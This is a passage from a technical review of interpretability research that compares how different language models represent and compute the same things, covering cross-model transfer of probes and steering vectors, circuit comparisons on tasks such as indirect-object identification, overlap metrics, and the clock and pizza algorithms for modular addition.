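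Their steering experiments are better evidence. They fitted maps between layers at similar depths on ten million tokens of general text, then steered Gemma-2 9B with vectors mapped from the 2B model. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference between two answers. For most tasks, the effects of the transferred vectors correlated highly with those of the larger model's own vectors. In examples of generated text, a transferred vector made the larger model bring up dogs. Their formula adds the map's offset to the steering vector, which the derivation above doesn't justify, so the results may understate how well the directions transfer.

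*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025), a concurrent study, offers less support for linear maps. It transferred steering vectors mainly between models of different sizes in one family, for purposes such as removing planted backdoors. Bello and colleagues report that it relied mainly on a nonlinear map and got mixed or negative results with affine ones. They add that it trained the map on the same data used to derive the steering vectors, whereas they trained theirs on general text.

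### Probes and steering vectors across model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probing and steering directions between models from three families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used one layer per model, a little before the middle (layers 14, 14 and 21). They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, so the fitting did not use data about the concepts under test. Those concepts were truthfulness, taken from questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, taken from restaurant and shop reviews.

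They first compared directions within each model. The usual steering vector is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation on texts with the property minus the average on texts without it. A good probe also has to avoid directions in which texts vary for unrelated reasons. They connected the two with a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In every model and for both concepts, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference. Each comparison set the strength of steering so that all directions disturbed predictions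 on unrelated text equally.

For transfers between models, they therefore used the best kind of direction for probing and the mean difference for steering. They scored each against the target's own direction:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{R_{\text{moved}} - 0.5}{R_{\text{own}} - 0.5}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{S_{\text{moved}}}{S_{\text{own}}}$$

$R$ is the same ranking score as in the MATCHA probe tests, where 0.5 is chance, and $S$ is the size of the steering effect. If the target's own probe scores 0.96 and the moved probe scores 0.90, $\rho_{\text{probe}}$ is 0.40/0.46, or 0.87. The table also includes results for the wrong rule and for probes moved by Procrustes alignment.

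| Concept and pair | Probe, correct rule | Probe, steering rule | Probe, Procrustes | Steering, correct rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truth, Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truth, Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Truth, Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
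| Truth, Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Truth, Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Gemma | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
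| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, and by this standard nine cases were inconclusive. In one case, the probe transferred strongly and the steering vector weakly, and in the other two, both transferred strongly.

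The gap between probing and steering is also smaller than it looks. The target models' own probes scored nearly perfectly, and near the top of the scale a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes while its score hardly falls. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the scores to a measure of separation that has no such ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation and beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases come from three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them. The results suggest that probes transfer more reliably than steering vectors, but do not establish by how much.

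The difference between the two rules is much clearer. Using the steering rule for probes ruined every transfer into Gemma, and using the probe rule for steering ruined every transfer out of it. Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that has little to do with either concept, and the two rules treat it very differently. A researcher who used the wrong rule could easily have concluded that Gemma doesn't share these features with the other models.

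Procrustes alignment matched the correct rule in ten cases and did worse in the two transfers of sentiment into Gemma. In most cases, a rotation was enough to carry a probe between families, even though the models differ in width. Sadeghi and Becker did not try Procrustes alignment for steering, but *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) did, and found that it translated steering vectors better than the other methods tested, including linear regression. The translated vectors scored an average of 5.6 points below the model's own on a measure that the paper calls faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of circuits.

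*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test, in which the rotation is fitted on steering vectors for one set of words and tested on words that share no stem with them. The controls are a random direction and a rotation fitted on wrongly paired words. A rotation that beats both must have captured something about how the two spaces correspond beyond the words used to fit it.

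### Why one study found nothing in the middle layers

All these transfers used layers well before the last one. Gorbett and Jana (2026) conclude in *Ventriloquist LLMs* that linear maps between models work only at the last one or two layers, which seems to contradict these results. They fitted affine maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths and had the combined models answer 100 multiple-choice exam questions.

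| Depth of the map | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

The target model contributes little to the results at the last layer, because the source has already run all its layers and the target supplies only the output head, the final matrix that turns an activation into scores for each token. Each combination answered the same share of questions correctly as its source did alone, 70% for Qwen and 58% for Llama. The success of such combinations depended heavily on whether the two tokenizers split text in the same way ($r = 0.90$ over 23 pairs), which is expected if the map mostly translates one vocabulary into another.

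The zeros at the middle layers are harder to interpret. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding the converted activation through the target's output head, but don't mention running the target's remaining layers first. If they skipped those layers, the test was unfair, because the output head normally receives activations that have passed through all of them. Llama's own layer 16 activations might also have produced nonsense if fed directly to its output head, and the study doesn't include this control.

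Gorbett and Jana also argue that a bad fit can't explain the failure, because the maps at the middle layers fitted the training data almost perfectly, to within about $10^{-12}$. But each coordinate of a map has only about 4,000 adjustable numbers, while the training data contained 1.55 million pairs of tokens, so a near-perfect fit would require the two models to be almost exactly linear transformations of each other. The figure more likely measures how accurately the computer solved the equations, in which case the maps could still have fitted badly.

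Kotama and colleagues did run the remaining layers. They joined instruction-tuned versions of Pythia 6.9B, a transformer, and RWKV-4 7B, a recurrent network that processes text without storing all earlier tokens. A single small nonlinear network, called an adapter, converted activations at any of the 32 layers. It recovered 56% of the variance in Pythia's activations from RWKV's, and 59% in the other direction. When they paired the tokens at random, the predictions became worse than guessing the average.

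The combined models could answer science questions, so converted activations from the middle layers can be useful to another architecture. A model with its first five layers from Pythia and the other 27 from RWKV was not significantly different in accuracy from RWKV alone. No combination matched Pythia, the better of the two original models, and predictions became much worse on Wikipedia text, which the adapter had not seen in training. When Kotama and colleagues replaced the adapter with an affine map, accuracy fell by 8 to 23 percentage points for RWKV feeding Pythia, but hardly changed for Pythia feeding RWKV.

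The two models were an easy pair, though, because they have the same tokenizer, width and depth, and were trained on much of the same text. The experiment also does little to identify corresponding layers. A linear map predicted almost any layer of one model from almost any layer of the other, and the layer with the same number was the best match for only 3 of the 32.

### Why a single direction is easier to carry

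A single direction seems to demand much less of a map than a whole activation does. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, yet the probes kept most of their performance. The error in a moved probe's score is

$$w^\top(h_A - N h_B - c)$$

which depends only on the map's error along $w$. The map can be wrong about everything else without affecting the score, as with optimal transport in the comparison with MATCHA.

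Steering is more demanding than probing because B's later layers respond to the whole vector $M\delta$, so any error in it pushes the model in an unintended direction. Sadeghi and Becker limited the total disturbance to unrelated text, so a vector with many such errors had to be weaker. This may explain part of the gap between steering and probing, and they acknowledge that some of the loss could come from the maps rather than the models. Still, steering only adds a vector to B's own activation. Stitching replaces the entire activation, so B has to work with every error in the map, and the errors can build up from one token to the next when B generates text.

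The lower demand also makes a successful transfer less informative. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own mean difference, although they were nearly at right angles to it (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02). Different directions can therefore steer a model in the same way. A transferred steering vector that works is good evidence that the target model responds to the feature, but it doesn't establish that the model's own computation uses that direction, or which heads write it.

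### Exchanging activations in both directions

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), sets a stricter test than ordinary stitching. It exchanges only the part of the activation that matters for the behaviour, and the exchange has to work both ways. Each model gets its own learned rotation, $Q_A$ or $Q_B$ (with an overall scale factor), which is meant to collect the relevant information in the first few coordinates. A matrix $D$ picks out these coordinates, and the intervention on B is

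$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\bigl[(I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\bigr]$$

B keeps its own values for the other coordinates.

Grant tested this on small networks that had learned to count. Each network reads a number of items followed by a signal, and must then produce one response per item. Suppose network A has counted five items and network B has counted two.

1. Rotate both activations.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of B's rotated activation with A's.
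3. Rotate B's activation back and let B continue.

If both networks store the count in a compatible form, B should now produce five responses. Training adjusts the rotations to make such exchanges work as well as possible from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same network. The exchanges within a network make the method less likely to rely on information that the network does not use. The final score is the accuracy on new exchanges in the worse direction.

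For two GRUs, a kind of recurrent network, four coordinates out of 128 were enough. An ordinary stitch achieved nearly perfect accuracy with two. Grant explains that a stitch overwrites the whole activation, so it only has to learn one activation that works for each output. The stitch can also use information in A that has no effect on A's own behaviour. It can therefore succeed when the networks have less in common.

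Intervention can reveal differences between algorithms that similarity scores miss, as a comparison of a GRU and a two-layer transformer shows. CKA and a correlation of distances both indicated some similarity between the two networks' hidden layers, but exchanging activations between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that these transformers count the items again at every step, so replacing the transformer's current activation doesn't change the number of responses. The GRU instead relies on a running count. The two networks therefore do the task equally well with different algorithms.

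Exchanges were also less accurate between GRUs trained on different tasks, such as copying the count versus rounding it to a multiple of three, so even networks of the same design can encode numbers differently. In a larger test, Grant finetuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be toxic or non-toxic. Toxic copies exchanged activations more successfully with each other than with non-toxic ones. All the copies began with the same weights, so the test doesn't establish that the method works across model families.

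Grant also adapted the method for comparisons with brains, where such exchanges are rarely possible. This version uses an earlier recording with the right count as its training target, instead of the brain's behaviour after an exchange. Grant simulated this with two GRUs, and the training was not allowed to change one of them. This version did better than stitching when Grant tested exchanges into that network, though confirming such a result in a real brain would still require stimulation.

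A successful exchange shows only that two models store interchangeable information at a given layer and token position. To find out whether the models share a circuit, researchers have to compare the circuits themselves.

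## Circuits found separately in several models and then compared

To compare circuits, researchers usually search for a task's circuit separately in each model and then check how closely the results agree, though deciding what counts as agreement is the hard part. This approach takes far more work than fitting a map, but it works for models of any width and depth because it doesn't require researchers to match units in advance.

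### Indirect-object identification in two sizes of GPT-2

Researchers have compared models most often on indirect-object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "After Anna and Paul left the office, Paul sent a letter to" and should continue with "Anna", the indirect object, rather than "Paul", the subject. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and explains how the model does this.

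The main tool was path patching. Like activation patching, it replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but it lets the change reach only a chosen receiver, such as the final scores or the queries of a later head. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. Tracing these effects backwards from the model's output identified 26 heads, which fall into seven roles.

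| Role | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record at "left" that the token before it was "Paul" |
| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "Paul" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | Attend from the second "Paul" to "left" and send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "Paul" |
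| Name mover | Attend to "Anna" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Attend to "Anna" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | Take over when an experimenter switches off the name movers |

The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, although GPT-2 small can't do the task when all those after the first layer are off.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching in the larger GPT-2 medium. They found the same roles, but the negative name movers affect the answer differently. In both models, these heads lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, they attend to all the names and mostly work against the right answer, which may keep the model from being overconfident. GPT-2 medium has one active head of this kind, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the subject.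 Lowering the subject's score helps the model, and this head contributes more to the right answer than any other.

### The same task in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints each. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. A connection, or edge, is a route through the residual stream from one component to a later one. Path patching every connection in so many models would have taken too long, so they used EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of all connections from a fixed number of runs.

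They then scored the heads in each circuit with tests for known roles. Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of all sizes, during or just before the models improved on IOI. Heads sometimes performed their roles more weakly later in training, and other heads took over. But the algorithm stayed the same, and it was similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components.

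This is good evidence for a shared algorithm within the Pythia series. It's weaker evidence that Pythia has no additional mechanism of its own, because the tests for each role came from earlier work on other models. A head with a role nobody had described would have scored low on all of them.

Tigges and colleagues also found a difference between Pythia and GPT-2 small in copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that appeared earlier and that the model is already about to predict. These heads suppress the right name in GPT-2 small but the wrong one in Pythia. They explain that both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads respond to the one that occurs more often. The negative name mover in GPT-2 medium also suppresses the wrong name, so which name these heads suppress may depend on model size, or on what earlier heads have already done, as much as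 on model family.

### A transformer and a state-space model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared two models with less in common, a Mamba model of 130 million parameters and Pythia 160M. Mamba is a state-space model. It has no attention heads and instead carries a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Each layer also has a short convolution that mixes the current token with the three before it. The two models have the same width, tokenizer and training data, but Pythia has 12 layers to Mamba's 24.

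They first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature $i$, they found the most similar Mamba feature over a million tokens of web text:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(v_i, u_j)$$

where $v_i$ and $u_j$ are the strengths of the two features on each token. They also computed the same score for a Pythia model trained with a different random seed, and for a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

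| Pythia's features compared with those of | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with new SAEs | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The correlation of 0.74 is hard to interpret alone, but the other two rows make it clear that changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed does. Single neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between the two models.

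The measure makes high scores easier to get because several Pythia features can share one partner, and Mamba's extra layers provide twice as many candidates as the second Pythia model. Many of the best matches were also simple features that respond to one token. Features for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because both models responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. However, over 60% of the features scored about the same against Mamba as against the other Pythia model, so simple features alone can't explain the result. Matched features also tended to sit at similar relative depths, with those in Pythia's layer 5 most often having partners around Mamba's layer 10.

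Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find Mamba's induction circuit. In a text that begins "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later repeats "Ada", the circuit works as follows:

1. At "wrote", the convolution in layer 17 combines information from "Ada" and "Lovelace".
2. The layer writes the combination into its state, which carries it forward.
3. At the second "Ada", the model uses the current token to look up "Lovelace" in the state.

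Both architectures store a token together with the one before it and use the earlier token to find the later one. A transformer needs two layers for this, whereas Mamba joins and stores the two tokens in a single layer. Mamba also stores the pair one token late, at "wrote", although it could have done so at "Lovelace". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a preliminary study of IOI and don't know what causes it.

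In this case, Mamba and Pythia seem to share an algorithm even though Mamba has no attention heads to pair with Pythia's. The evidence is a diagram of each circuit and a judgement that the two diagrams are alike. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of the features, but acknowledge that they did not do so for the circuits.

### Comparing numbers in three model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, studies how six models answer questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?". Each model was right at least 98% of the time. The researchers swapped the two numbers to turn a "yes" prompt into a "no" prompt, patched the output of each attention head at the last token, and measured what share of the difference between the two prompts each patch restored.

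| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Share restored | Next head | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 17.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 13.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 38.14 | 0.07 |

In the four Qwen models, the strongest head lies between 61% and 67% of the way through the layers. Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" prompts overlapped before the layer with the strongest head and separated after it. In Llama, they had separated by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. Bhardia and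 colleagues conclude that a few heads create the signal in Qwen, while in the other two families it appears earlier and many components contribute to it.

The table supports this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head restored slightly more than Qwen2.5 7B's. It also restored about 2.6 times as much as Llama's next head, compared with at most about twice as much in the Qwen models. The evidence for Llama therefore comes from the plots, which can miss a signal outside the two plotted directions. In Qwen3 1.7B, head 15.9 restored 0.17 by itself and passes information to both strong heads in layer 17, so useful information had reached the last token before the two kinds of prompt separated in the plot. Training a probe at every layer would be a fairer test of when the answer is present in each model.

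The circuits within the Qwen family also match less closely than one would expect from the strong heads alone. In the two smallest models, path patching found a single earlier head that feeds both strong heads, with effects of 0.10 to 0.25. In the 4B and 7B models, the largest effects along any path were 0.02 and 0.06, respectively. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace paths in Llama or Gemma because they saw no clear set of heads to start from. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a different circuit from a similar one that these tools missed.

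### Heads that look alike but do different work

Finding heads by their attention patterns is quick and works for any transformer. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether heads found this way have the same causal role in three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token. For four tasks, Xu picked groups of heads with a given attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers.

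The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost on IOI.

| Heads removed | Pythia (90% before) | OLMo (88% before) | OLMoE (59% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia depended most on its previous-token heads, OLMo on heads with the S-inhibition pattern, and OLMoE on heads with the name-mover pattern. Accuracy didn't reflect every effect, though. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the right name's average lead in raw score over the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95.

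Pythia's name-mover heads apparently matter, but other parts of the model can compensate when only these heads are missing, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Xu concludes that the name movers only accompany the computation, since removing them slightly improved performance. But when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

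The attention pattern alone also can't identify a name mover. GPT-2 small's negative name movers attend to the same name but lower its score instead of raising it. A group picked by attention alone can contain both kinds, and the effects of removing them together would partly cancel. To rule this out, *Interpretability in the Wild* also checked what its name movers copied. When one of these heads attended to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

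Xu's clearest example of a misleading pattern comes from another task, in which the model reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them. Removing the five Pythia heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of any text.

This is a preprint by a single author, with one trained copy of each model. Xu's main claim is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model depended most on the same kind of head to a similar degree, but the results contain an exception. On the task about cities, OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads, and each model lost about 41% of its accuracy when those heads were removed. Xu also states that GPT-2 small can't do IOI, preferring the right name only 57% of the time. This conflicts with the 99.3% reported in *Interpretability in the Wild* and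 the accuracy of about 80% measured in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison of the three larger models, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

Another limitation is that each model was trained only once. Trott found that the layer of a head with a given function can change with the seed, so the kind of head a model depends on most might change too. Xu acknowledges that testing this would require retraining the models.

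### Different circuits in one model

Circuits can differ even within one model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. Some IOI variants, for example, used three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on related variants. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 had both circuits work on each other's variant, 86 had only one do so, and 7 had neither.

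Some failures were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in a given box. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Other failures may be small, because Rai and colleagues counted any drop in faithfulness as a failure if it exceeded the uncertainty from their choice of test prompts. That margin doesn't cover variation between repeated searches for the same circuit.

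They also showed that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Almost all its connections were in at least one of those circuits. If one group studies IOI with two names and another studies it with three, their circuits may therefore differ even if their models work identically.

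Circuits with different structures can also share a mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using common tokens in some prompts and rare tokens in others. The circuits had many different connections, even when the search was repeated with new prompts of the same kind. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The search apparently finds one of many subsets of connections that can perform the task. The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, though, since in the largest model those for common tokens reached only 72% accuracy on rare ones.

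Bayat Makou and colleagues also created a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their tests detected that copying and answering from memory used different mechanisms, so the method can find differences when they are large enough.

The result also depends on how strictly the experimenter isolates a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits may therefore both look faithful because the test restores much of the surrounding model.

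### One circuit for many tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimated importance, and they defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then switched off each circuit and measured

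$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the loss of accuracy on a task when its own circuit is off, and $\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss on that task when another task's circuit is off instead.

The gap was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with another method, so removing the circuit for addition, for example, would typically hurt IOI about as much as removing the circuit for IOI. The circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Specificity may be low partly because the intervention is severe. If switching off several whole MLP blocks leaves the model unable to do any task, the test can't show which of the other components are specific to one task.

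Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points. But they varied from prompt to prompt, and a task's shared circuit typically included only about 4% of the neurons selected for a given prompt. Preliminary results for SAE features in one Gemma model were similar. Agreement between two models at the level of whole components may therefore have little to do with the task, and differences between their neuron circuits may also occur between two prompts in one model.

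### Why overlap needs a baseline

These studies mostly measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components or connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits each contain a share $p$ of the model's parts, chosen at random, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the parts. This is the wrong baseline for published figures, although nearly all of them are well above it. The next table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits found within single models.

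| Circuits compared | Parts counted | Overlap | Do the circuits work alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, two search methods (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 | – |
| Same task, repeated search in Pythia 1.4B (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Connections | 0.39 | Largely |
| Two variants, neither circuit works on the other (Rai and colleagues) | Connections | 0.45 | No |
| Two variants, both circuits work on each other (Rai and colleagues) | Connections | 0.54 | Yes |
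| Different tasks, same search method (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | Removing either does similar harm |

The circuits in the table differ in size and in which parts are counted, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But they show that no level of overlap reliably indicates a shared mechanism. Circuits that do the same job overlapped by 0.39 in one study, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 in another. The search method alone made more difference than the task. The overlap between repeated searches also varies with the model, from 0.80 in Pythia 70M to 0.39 in Pythia 1.4B, partly because the smaller model's circuits contain about 31% of its connections and the larger model's only 3%.

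The overlap index for two different models is defined only after the researcher has decided which component in one corresponds to which in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher pairs up the components and finds that the two models' IOI circuits overlap by 0.50. The first model's IOI circuit overlaps with the second model's addition circuit by 0.48, and repeated searches for the IOI circuit within one model agree at 0.60. The overlap of 0.50 is then close to the most expected for a perfect match, but it is also barely higher than the overlap with an unrelated task. Only 0.02 of the 0.12 between the two reference points is specific to IOI. With just one reference point, the researcher could report either strong agreement or none, depending on which one was used.

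Matching heads by role avoids some of these problems, because it ignores how heads are numbered and allows one source head to correspond to several target heads. It can show that two models divide a task into similar steps, as in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the match depends on the tests used to assign the roles. A test of attention alone would give the same label to heads with opposite effects, and even heads with the same well-established role may help one model and hinder another.

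### Causal tests of a proposed match

Switching off an attention head shows, at best, that its own model depends on it. Two heads that are each necessary in their own models may still do different things. The evidence for a match is stronger when researchers can use it to correctly predict how intervening on one head will change other heads.

Merullo and colleagues ran such a test on a second task in GPT-2 medium. The model reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. It always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads most important for this task or for IOI, 25 were important for both, four only for IOI and three only for the colours, an overlap of 0.78. Shared MLP blocks can't explain this overlap, because the count includes only heads.

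The four heads that were important only for IOI were three inhibition heads and the negative mover. The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues predicted from the IOI circuit that if the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads would attend less to those colours. They forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%.

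The experimenters had to know the right answers to do this, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. The negative mover's part in the improvement is unsurprising, because this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, since changing only their attention raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads shifted their attention away from the wrong colours, as predicted.

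The same design would work across model families. A researcher would take the relations between heads from the source circuit, intervene on the supposed counterpart of one head in the target model, and check whether the counterparts of later heads change as predicted. Among the comparisons across families, Tigges and colleagues' path patching in Pythia comes closest because it checked how the heads in the proposed roles affect each other. Xu's experiments tested only whether removing each group of heads changed the final answer.

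## Tests on networks whose algorithm is known, and what theory allows

Nobody has a complete account of how GPT-2 or Pythia picks the right name, so researchers can't check a comparison of their circuits against a known answer. Small networks trained on arithmetic are better suited to testing whether networks that behave the same way use the same mechanism. They can learn their task almost perfectly, and researchers can run them on every possible input and inspect every neuron. Even so, researchers have disagreed for years about whether these networks share an algorithm.

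### Adding numbers on a circle

The usual task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on this task and concluded that it used trigonometry. It places each number $t$ on a circle at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each number is 30 degrees further around the circle than the previous one.

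1. The network looks up the two points. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).
2. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(300°+90°) = 0.5\cdot 0 - (-0.87)\cdot 1 = 0.87$$
$$\sin(300°+90°) = (-0.87)\cdot 0 + 0.5\cdot 1 = 0.5$$

3. It scores every candidate answer $c$ by how well its point matches (0.87, 0.5), which gives $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The number 1 is at exactly this point and scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

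With $p = 59$, the best wrong answers on this circle would score 0.994, barely less than the right answer. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described a second one. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. They therefore also trained a transformer with constant attention, which can only add the two sets of coordinates before the MLP block.

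Their explanation is that this network works with the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is on a line through the centre at 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line (or at the centre), so the network only has to find the line and double its angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The lines divide the circle into slices, so they called this method the pizza. Its score for an answer $c$ is

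$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26 instead of 1. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. The network has to rely on other circles for such pairs.

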